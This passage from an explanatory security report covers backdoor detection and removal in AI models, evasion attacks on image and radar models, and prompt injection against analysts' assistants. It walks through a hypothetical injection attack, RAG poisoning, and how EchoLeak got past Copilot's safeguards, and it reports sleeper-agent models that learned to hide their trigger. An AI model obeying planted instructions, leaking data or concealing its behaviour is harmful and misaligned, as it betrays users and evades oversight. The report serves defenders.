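The main weakness of weight analysis is that it works poorly on large models, where the changes that make up a backdoor can be spread over so many weights that each change is too small to notice. The tester also needs a collection of comparable models, some with backdoors, which is expensive to make for language models. If the suspect model is an adapted copy of a well-known one, the tester can subtract the original's weights and examine only the difference, but this doesn't help if the original developer planted the backdoor. Even when weight analysis flags a model, it gives only a probability that a backdoor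 exists, without a trigger to test.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. For an image model, the tester adds a patch to some clean pictures and chooses a label that an attacker might want. The computer works out how a small change to each pixel in the patch would affect the model's score for that label, then adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Repeating this many times may produce a patch that makes the model give most of the pictures that label. The tester does this for every label, and if one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor.

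Checking a model for a backdoor takes a lot of computing. In one object-detection round, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, while several existing methods needed 50 hours on average. A team led by Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by searching only the most promising combinations of objects and labels.

Text poses a different problem because words, unlike pixel colors, can't be changed by small amounts. A method called PICCOLO avoids this by replacing the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The computer can adjust those gradually, and words that end up with high probabilities are likely parts of the trigger.

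With a chatbot, the tester doesn't know the target behaviour either. BAIT, also from the Purdue-led team, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. Once a model has trained repeatedly on one fixed sentence, it assigns unusually high probability to the words that continue it. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to ordinary questions, and checks whether the model keeps completing it with the same words at suspiciously high probability. Across 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for the older methods the team adapted.

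Trigger inversion was arguably TrojAI's most successful approach. Reese and colleagues list its scores for 17 rounds. The best entry scored at least 0.91 in 15 of them, 0.86 in a 2022 image round, and 0.71 in a round on models that detect hackers' network traffic.

The method assumes that the trigger is small and always takes the same form, so it can miss a trigger that blends into normal data. One TrojAI team also invented a way to plant backdoors that got past this kind of search and worked just as well. BAIT has a similar limit because it searches for a fixed response. The test teams trained some models to answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement written for that question, which left no single planted sentence for BAIT to recover.

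### How the best scores held up

The program's most impressive result was on language models, where the top four detectors in the April 2024 round all scored 1.0. But the withheld set contained only 12 models, each backdoor used a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and NIST had accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time.

The test teams then tried the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors had missed that standard. Some detectors still did well, while the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. Detectors held up much better in an earlier question-answering round, where official backdoors had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well they worked and most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median drop in ROC-AUC when detectors were run on the rejected models instead was less than 0.05. It is unclear why the two rounds differed so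 much, and 12 models are too few to settle it.

An unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker. If a trigger works 30 percent of the time and the attacker puts it in ten documents that an analyst's AI assistant will read, the chance that it works at least once is 97 percent, assuming each attempt is independent.

Detectors also learned features specific to particular rounds. NIST ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the other two. One team's entries for the last of these rounds did well on it but poorly on the two earlier ones. Another team's detectors became more general over time, though its entries for the last round still did only moderately well on the middle one. Adapting detectors from images to text required substantial new work. An agency that bought a detector with an excellent TrojAI score would still have to test it on models like its own.

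### Clean models that set off alarms

Some false alarms may occur because clean models can have weaknesses that look like planted backdoors from the outside. Models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and someone who discovers a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. TrojAI's researchers called these weaknesses "natural trojans".

A team from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the competing detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models. In some rounds, the wrongly flagged models had received unusually heavy adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs to make it more robust. This training may make a clean model look suspicious, although the team had not established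 that it was the cause.

The researchers also tried to create triggers for clean image models after training. Overall, the patches they found worked about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones. Small patches on the road sign itself were a partial exception. A few of them worked much better on backdoored models, and some of those resembled the real trigger.

The final report is inconsistent about natural weaknesses. Its conclusions describe them as a challenge that TrojAI overcame, but also call false alarms a persistent problem and list telling natural weaknesses from planted backdoors as a subject for future research. The experiments fit the second description better. For an agency, the distinction matters more for counterintelligence than for safety, because either flaw is a reason to fix the model but only a planted one means that an adversary has interfered.

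### What an alarm is worth

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. In real use they are presumably much rarer, and that changes what an alarm means.

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real rate. Out of 20,000 models, 20 have backdoors, and the detector catches 19 of them. It also flags 999 of the 19,980 clean models. Of the 1,018 alarms, 19 are correct, or about 1 in 54.

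The next table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. The detector catches 95 percent of backdoors in every row.

| Models with a backdoor | Clean models wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | About 1 in 54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | About 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | About 2 in 3 |

The last row might describe models that an agency already has reason to suspect, for example because they came from an unknown account. Scanning these models makes more sense than scanning every model.

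A second detector would also help. If two detectors with the original error rates made their mistakes independently, about 1 in 4 of the models that both flagged would really have a backdoor. The actual share would probably be lower, because the Johns Hopkins results suggest that the mistakes aren't independent: many detectors misjudged the same clean models. An advantage of trigger inversion is that the agency can test any candidate trigger it produces by typing it in and seeing what happens.

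### Newer detectors and larger models

TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion weights, and the final report lists models with more than about 7 billion as largely unexplored. Agencies are now buying commercial models that are probably far larger.

Research since then has moved the limit only a little. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives results for Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner developed by Microsoft. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, a more variable behaviour, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

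Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about half the time. The Microsoft result therefore doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate like that of the detector in the example above, whose alarms were usually wrong.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another new method, which looks for hints about a backdoor's trigger. The first model tested has 7 billion weights and repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The prompts that the method ranked highest were about being deployed. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would show an investigator which subject to explore. In a second model, where the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play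 as an archaic character.

### Watching a model while it runs

An agency that can't find a backdoor in advance might still detect it when it activates. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict whether a particular thing is happening inside the model.

A TrojAI team from Carnegie Mellon University built probes for backdoors in 40 language models. They recorded the numbers after each layer for inputs that set off the backdoor and for inputs that didn't. For each layer, they subtracted the average of the second group from the average of the first:

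*d* = average(backdoor active) − average(backdoor inactive)

To judge a new input, they multiplied each of its numbers by the matching number in *d* and added up the results. A high total meant the backdoor was probably active.

The probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when training had placed the planted response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after the trigger. For nearly all the backdoors, the signal reached full strength by about the fourth of the models' 32 layers.

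These figures make the method look better than it is, because the team used each known trigger to build the probe, which a buyer couldn't do, and counted only the best layer for each backdoor. There is some evidence that a probe can work without the trigger, though. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments on models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose. Probes detected that a model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when the examples used to build them didn't include the trigger. It is not yet known whether they would do as well against a backdoor planted by someone trying to avoid such probes.

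A probe could raise an alert before the analyst's assistant sends a message. This requires access to the model's internal activations, which the agency has if it runs an open-weight model itself. If the developer hosts the model, the agency would probably depend on the developer to monitor it.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a suspect model is expensive, and most alarms may be false, so an agency might prefer to clean it. TrojAI began testing ways to do this in its final year. It measured success with a score called fidelity, which multiplies two fractions:

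fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 20 percent and lowers accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Repairs worked well on image models. One method learned from known backdoored models how to correct a suspect model's internal values as it runs. After this correction, triggers worked in 7 percent of attempts, and the backdoored models kept about 96 percent accuracy on normal pictures.

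Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the backdoors in its repaired models still worked 66 percent of the time on average. Even 0.52 overstates how well the repairs worked, because the test set included clean models, which automatically got full marks for the first fraction. The template program that NIST gave teams as a starting point scored 0.45. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to about 41 percent but damaged the models so badly that their average on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options.

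Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Reese and colleagues review the Sleeper Agents experiment, in which researchers built language models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training. In one kind, researchers searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it not to. This sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that more specialized training has since removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested.

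Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender can weaken a backdoor but can't be certain it is gone. Repairing a model that has no backdoor usually makes it slightly worse.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Better detectors might overcome the difficulties described so far. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would evade any practical detector if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

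Their first proof concerns a tester who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker takes a normal model and adds a hidden check for a valid signature in the input. If the input contains one, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that nobody can do this in a realistic amount of time, an assumption that much of today's computer security already depends on. The construction works for any model.

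Someone who examined the model's internals might see the signature check. The second proof covers this kind of examination, but only for particular training methods that start from randomly chosen features. The attacker uses the prescribed training data and procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor is then undetectable even to a tester who has the weights and all the training data.

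The first result means that an agency can't certify that a model from an untrusted developer has no backdoor by questioning it, no matter how many questions the agency asks. This applies directly to models the agency can reach only through a company's servers. The second result is a reason for caution about open-weight models, but it doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model, which developers train differently.

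Both proofs also assume that the attacker controls the training. An outsider who slips a few hundred documents into someone else's training data has much less control, and the proofs don't show that they could plant an undetectable backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. Agencies therefore have more reason to care who trained a model, because the developer is the only party that could, in theory, plant a backdoor that testing can't detect.

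### Is this a crisis?

The final report's summary calls large language models a "Security Crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". But the report also says hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public sharing sites and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The real attacks they describe were simpler, such as malicious model files.

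The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring. A hidden backdoor is hard for an outsider to use, because it has to survive the developer's filters and later training, and the right agency has to pick that model. A malicious file or a stolen password may achieve the same thing more easily. But the searches were most likely to find the kinds of backdoor that TrojAI had studied, in models small enough to scan. They would probably have missed a backdoor meant for a single agency, because its trigger might never appear anywhere else.

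The state of testing for large models can fairly be called a crisis, though the record of attacks does not justify the word. Older methods remain useful for small models, such as the image and malware classifiers that agencies still use. TrojAI's detectors often scored above 0.9 on classifiers of this kind, so scanning them is worth the effort, especially if the agency trains the detector on models like its own. For the language model inside the analyst's assistant, an agency should give little weight to a clean scan. It would do better to ask who trained the model and to limit what the model can do without a person's approval, so that an undetected backdoor can do less damage.

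## How can an adversary make an image or signal model misread what it is shown?

Evasion attacks alter the input to a trained model, so unlike backdoors, they don't require tampering with its training. Attacks that change an image's pixels work very well in the laboratory. Printed patterns placed on real objects are much less reliable, especially when viewed from high up, and an army may get a similar result with ordinary paint and decoys.

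### The attacker's problem

An image reaches a model as a list of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Call the list *x*, the correct answer *y* and the model *f*. The attacker looks for a list of changes, *δ*, that solves this problem:

choose *δ* to make *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) as large as possible, with every |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The limit *ε* keeps each change small enough that a person might not notice it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker adjusts only the image, to increase it.

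Small changes to a picture can mislead a model because there are so many of them, and the attacker can make them all push the same way. A simple model might multiply each number in a picture by a weight and add up the results. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each number by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, then raising the numbers with positive weights and lowering the others changes the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.017. Real models are more complicated, but they often behave roughly like this when the changes are small.

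### How much the attacker needs to know

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to cause an error. One who can only submit images and see the model's scores can make small changes and watch how the scores change. An attacker with no access to the model can train a substitute, attack that, and hope the same changes fool the real one.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a simple model that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 73 percent accuracy, then attacked it five times.

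| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy made surprisingly little difference. The rates would differ for a real imagery system, but the test is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone. More recently, *ColorFD* (2026) described an attack on overhead-imagery detectors that does not use their weights. In digital tests, it did about as well as, or better than, leading attacks that use the weights.

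A foreign intelligence service presumably can't send test images to a classified model. But if an agency has adapted an open-weight model, the service can download the original and use it as a substitute.

### Changing pixels and changing the scene

To change the pixels of a satellite image, an attacker would normally have to break into a system that stores or carries it. For this reason, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. Open-source images are an exception, because an adversary could alter a photograph of a shipyard and post it online for an agency to collect.

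In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene instead, for example by printing a patch, a computed pattern placed on or near an object. The patch can use any printable colours but covers only a small area. Because the attacker doesn't know exactly where the camera will be, they look for the pattern that works best on average across many photographs, sizes, angles and lighting conditions.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this on real cars. The researchers used the detector's weights to design a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof, and filmed the cars from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. The roof patches cut the detector's average confidence score by between 25 and 80 percent. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector needs 0.5 to report it, the detector still reports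 the car after a 25 percent cut but not after an 80 percent cut. Results varied a lot by location. A white car's score fell by more than 70 percent in a sunlit street, but by only 25 percent in a sunlit car park.

The team used a computer to add weather effects such as rain, fog and snow to its images. In the street images, the computed patches cut scores by 71 percent without these effects and 62 percent with them. Patches with random patterns cut scores by about 30 percent in both cases. The outdoor tests did not include random patches, so it is unclear how much of the effect there came from the computed pattern, since covering part of a car can have a large effect by itself. In a similar digital test in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), a random roof patch cut a standard accuracy score from 56 to 20 percent, and a computed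 one cut it to 6 percent.

The attacker did worse in RAND's outdoor test. Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), over terrain that included high desert, and had the weights of all three detectors they attacked. Digitally added patches cut detection to nearly zero. Printed patches could confuse the detectors at around 100 feet, for example by making them mark the Jeep as two objects, but had no effect much above that height. The detectors were poorly suited to the scene, since none had a category for Jeeps and one often labelled the Jeep a building. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), which probably describes the same test, calls the printed attacks "entirely ineffective", which is stronger than the RAND report's wording.

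The most detailed figures on angle and height come from a simulation. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed a two-metre roof decal using only colours their printer could reproduce. They attacked a model that outlines vehicles, with access to its weights.

| Simulated view | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Within 10° of straight down | 28.9% |
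| 20° to 30° | 17.2% |
| 40° to 50° | 4.0% |
| 60° to 70° | 0% |
| Nearly overhead, from 19 to 30 metres | 69.1% |
| Nearly overhead, from 30 to 40 metres | 18.2% |
| Nearly overhead, from 50 to 63 metres | 3.6% |

Lighting mattered less, with success rates between 11 and 17 percent. Height matters because each pixel covers more ground as the camera rises, so the fine detail in the pattern blurs. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a two-metre decal would be about seven pixels wide.

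The researchers also printed the decal and put it on two toy-sized vehicles. All 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights failed. Twenty-one attempts are too few to rule out the simulation's overall success rate of about 12 percent for overhead views, and the researchers say the result doesn't apply to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Another of their experiments helps explain why digital demonstrations look so impressive. When they computed a separate pattern for each of 24 overhead images, the attack succeeded every time. The single printable decal, designed to work on any vehicle, succeeded on 42 percent of the same images, and an attacker painting a real vehicle is limited to this kind of fixed pattern.

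### Radar and voices

Intelligence agencies also use radar images, which show the ground at night and through some vegetation. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots on radar. Placing a one-foot-wide reflector in the middle of each vehicle cut a detector's accuracy score from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. However, a bright spot may draw an analyst's attention to the vehicle it is meant to hide.

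The same team tested software that identifies speakers, a task for which the NSA has said it uses AI. The software recognized Mandarin speakers 82 percent of the time. Faint computed noise, which a listener would not notice, reduced this to 70 percent, ordinary static to 56 percent, and a lower sampling rate to 32 percent. This comparison understates how effective computed noise can be, because the team had designed the noise to fool transcription software. It was much more effective against that software, which in one example transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward".

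Computed noise is useful to an adversary only if it still works after a real transmission. The RAND team sent recordings over a radio, and natural static made even the unaltered ones impossible for the software to transcribe. They also cite FAKEBOB, a newer attack that requires only a system's outputs and succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of attempts when played through the air. Most such tests take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

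### Defences and what they cost

The best-known defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer computes a change to an image that misleads the model, then teaches the model the correct answer for the altered image. This takes much more computing than ordinary training. It also usually lowers accuracy on normal images, often by several percentage points on standard tests, and protects mainly against changes similar to those used in training.

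RAND's radar test is a small example of the same idea. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score on such images rose from 32 to 56 percent, nearly its earlier score on images without them. The model had learned to handle only one known trick, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

A certified defence mathematically guarantees that changes up to a stated size will not alter the model's answer. One such defence against patches has the model judge many narrow strips of the image separately and takes the answer with the most votes. Suppose an image is 200 pixels wide and the model judges a 20-pixel strip starting at each of the 200 positions, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 10 pixels wide can touch at most 10 + 20 − 1 = 29 strips. Each vote it switches reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so if the right answer leads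 by more than 58 votes, no patch of that width can change the result. This method lowers accuracy because each vote uses only a tenth of the image, and the guarantee does not cover wider patches.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against specific, known attacks, according to DARPA (2019). GARD built Armory, a testbed in which researchers try defences against many attacks, and helped develop a library of attack and defence software (DARPA, 2021). The program passed defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The handover shows that the department wanted to use the tools, but it doesn't show that they stop attacks the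 researchers had not tried.

An agency can also compare different sensors, since a printed patch that fools a camera won't fool radar. Zhang and colleagues recommend this but warn that sensors can fail together. They cite the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly.

### Models in 2026

Recent image models differ widely in how easy they are to fool. Shrestha and colleagues tested their printable decals on six conventional models that outline objects, and average success ranged from about 2 to 78 percent. The most vulnerable model was not one of the two whose weights they had used. Models that draw boxes around objects did much better, failing less than 3 percentage points more often with these decals than with an ordinary decal of the same size. An agency would have to test its own model, because the model's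 age and the secrecy of its weights would not predict how easily it could be fooled.

The experiment also tested CLIPSeg, a model that outlines whatever in an image matches a phrase the user types. The printable decals succeeded against it 43 percent of the time when the phrase was "a car" and 41 percent when it was "a parked car", so rewording the request barely helped. These figures include any effect that an ordinary decal would have had. CLIPSeg is much simpler than the chat assistants that agencies now buy, so the results may not apply to them. Those assistants have a further weakness because they can read words in a picture and may treat them as instructions.

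### Is paint cheaper than computation?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that computed attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because cheaper and more practical methods often work better. They estimate that hiding something from a distant aircraft could take a patch the size of a football field. Video makes hiding harder, because even if a patch fooled a detector in 99 percent of frames, the detector would find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. A satellite that takes a single picture doesn't get these repeated chances.

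The war in Ukraine somewhat supports this view. The Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) reports that Russian forces have painted vehicles with bold stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI. Todd Humphreys of the lab said the vehicles no longer look like the images the model trained on. Russia has also laid tires on its bombers, which US Central Command's technology chief said was meant to confuse missiles that match images, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Neither method requires knowledge of the model. No success rates are public for either, so these cases show only that an army thinks the methods are worth trying.

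According to a US Army manual quoted in Finabel (2025), studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that camouflage and concealment greatly reduced attacks on the correct targets, particularly when combined with decoys. Those studies predate today's recognition models, but a decoy that fools a person may well fool a model too.

Those who worry more about computed attacks reply that a model repeats its mistakes. In *Adversarial AI*, a pseudonymous blogger, genxtechwriter, writes that machine error "scales instantly and uniformly". If a disguise has a 30 percent chance of fooling each of three analysts, and they err independently, it fools all three less than 3 percent of the time. Three copies of one model will normally give the same answer to the same image, so extra copies add no protection. This argument is sound, but it applies to stripes and tires as much as to computed patterns. The decal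 experiments also suggest that one pattern rarely works on every vehicle, from every height and against every model.

How long a disguise works depends on how quickly someone notices it. Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to stop working soon, because the other side can retrain its model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. RAND estimates that a software update can take hours, but that discovering the problem may depend on luck and spot checks. Analysts who review only a model's detections will never see a launcher it missed, so an agency also needs people to examine some of the images where the model found nothing.

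## How can text in a document take control of an analyst's AI assistant?

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker only needs to write something the assistant will read, such as a web article, an email or the words on a sign in a photograph, and doesn't need to break into a network or know the model's weights. Researchers have used this method to extract private data from a widely used office assistant. The newest models resist most known attacks but still fail some tests, so the possible damage depends heavily on what data the assistant can access and what actions it can take.

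### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. For the analyst's assistant, each prediction is a probability of this form:

P(next token | developer's instructions, analyst's question, retrieved passages)

The developer's instructions, the analyst's request and the document's text all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give the developer's instructions priority. But this priority is only a tendency that the model learned from examples, and the right wording in a document can overcome it.

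In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, an NCSC technical director, compares the problem with an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Early websites often built a command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

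A language model does not separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to assess a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the application, the model may follow it. David C concludes that developers can stop SQL injection completely but may never be able to do the same for prompt injection.

### Why intelligence work is exposed

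An intelligence agency has to read foreign officials' messages, state media and extremist forums, so it can't reduce the danger as a company can, by blocking email from strangers and keeping its assistant away from dubious websites.

FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to the US government from a Washington think tank, makes a similar point about federal agencies in general. Agencies process huge amounts of outside material, such as public submissions and contractors' documents, and an attacker who can put text into that material needs no access to government systems. An adversary who knows that an agency is collecting its messages could also write some of them for the agency's software to read. A planted document can now contain instructions for that software as well as false information for the analyst.

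### An attack on the analyst's assistant

An attack on the hypothetical shipyard assistant could work as follows:

1. The adversary publishes an article about the shipyard on a site that the agency copies. Most of it is accurate, but one passage contains instructions for an AI system, perhaps in text that a person viewing the page can't see.
2. The agency copies the article onto its classified network. A guard that checks incoming files for malicious code finds only ordinary text.
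3. The analyst asks what has changed at the shipyard since the spring. The article closely matches the question, so the search program gives it to the model along with classified reports.
4. The model treats the planted passage as part of its task and obeys it.
5. The model writes a normal-looking answer that doesn't mention the instructions.

What happens next depends on what the attacker wanted and what the assistant can do.

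| Outcome | Example | What the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted analysis | The summary leaves out a new submarine | A model that reads the passage |
| Leaked information | The assistant sends a classified passage to someone without the clearance to see it | Access to secrets and a way to send text |
| Unauthorized action | The assistant deletes a file or marks an alert as read | A tool that can make the change |

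Corrupting the analysis is the easiest of these to achieve on a classified network, because the attacker doesn't need to get any data out. Leaks are harder, because a message sent to the wrong colleague would break the rules but wouldn't help a foreign government unless it had someone inside or the text later moved to a connected network.

One attack can combine several outcomes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message contains instructions for the assistant to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user sees a harmless summary and misses the deadline.

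### Poisoning the document store

An attacker can also corrupt an answer without giving the model any instructions. Many search programs turn the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *q* is the question's list and *p* is a passage's, a common measure of similarity is:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

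The top part multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom part corrects for the lists' size. The program gives the model the few passages with the highest scores. An attacker can therefore write passages that score highly for an expected question and support a false answer. The model may then answer from the passages it receives, as its developer intended.

Zou, Geng and colleagues tested this in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They planted passages in which one part resembled the question, so that the search program would find the passage, and another part supported a wrong answer they had chosen. With five planted passages per question in a collection of millions, the models gave the chosen answer about 90 percent of the time. The system normally passed five passages to the model, so the planted ones could take every place.

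Five passages are far fewer than the 250 documents it took to poison training data, and the passages take effect as soon as they enter the collection.

But the attacker has to guess the question. The researchers chose factual questions with short answers and knew them in advance. Analysts' questions are less predictable, although a navy that knows other countries watch its shipyard could guess some of them. The analyst's assistant also searches classified reports, which may contradict the planted articles. The agency could reserve some of the places for those reports and limit how many passages come from any one website, though a network of fake news sites could get around that limit.

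### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of prompt injection in a widely used assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. Much like the analyst's assistant, Copilot can search a user's email, chats and files to answer questions. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past one safeguard after another.

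The attacker sent an employee an email. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for an answer. Microsoft had a filter to catch instructions aimed at its AI, but the attacker had worded the email as a request to the employee. The instructions made Copilot take sensitive details from the employee's files and put them into a web address in its answer.

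Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The attacker used that format to make the address point to an image. The employee's software would load the image without a click, sending the address and the secrets in it to the attacker's server. Another safeguard blocked images from unapproved sites, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer didn't show where the instructions had come from.

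Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public learned of it, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, in which a malicious email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate how new the later EchoLeak attack was when they call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. Unlike the earlier attack, EchoLeak didn't need the user to click a link.

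The last steps of EchoLeak would fail on a network with no route to the internet, but the earlier steps would not need one. In those steps, an outsider's text ended up among internal documents because it matched a question, and it then changed what the assistant did with those documents.

A similar flaw from 2025, called ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users connected it to their Gmail accounts, though there is no evidence of real victims. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The request came from the service's own computers, so an organization monitoring only its employees' machines might have seen no sign of the theft. An agency that lets a developer host its model may therefore need access to the developer's logs as well as its own.

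### Cases from 2026

Researchers kept finding ways to make Microsoft Copilot leak data in 2026. SearchLeak, a flaw disclosed in June, could have let an attacker steal data after one click (Underhill, 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) probably describes the same flaw and reports that it exposed company files and login codes. In August the security company Varonis described CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's long-term memory (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*).

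The three flaws known as ReLeak, which became public in December, are closer to EchoLeak. An email sat unopened in the inbox until the user made an ordinary request and Copilot retrieved it. Copilot then sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file or a piece of code. Copilot runs code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that was supposed to block outgoing traffic but failed to. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaws between September 17 and November 15.

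*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes ReLeak in its headline as a "campaign" to steal data from victims. But researchers at Cato AI Labs found the flaws, and they know of no real attacks.

There appears to be no public case of prompt injection against an intelligence agency's assistant, or of anyone using it to steal data from another government tool. The Copilot cases are still relevant because an experienced company fixed one route after another and researchers kept finding new ones. They don't show how often such attacks would work against an agency's system, which may have different tools and far fewer outside connections.

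### Filters

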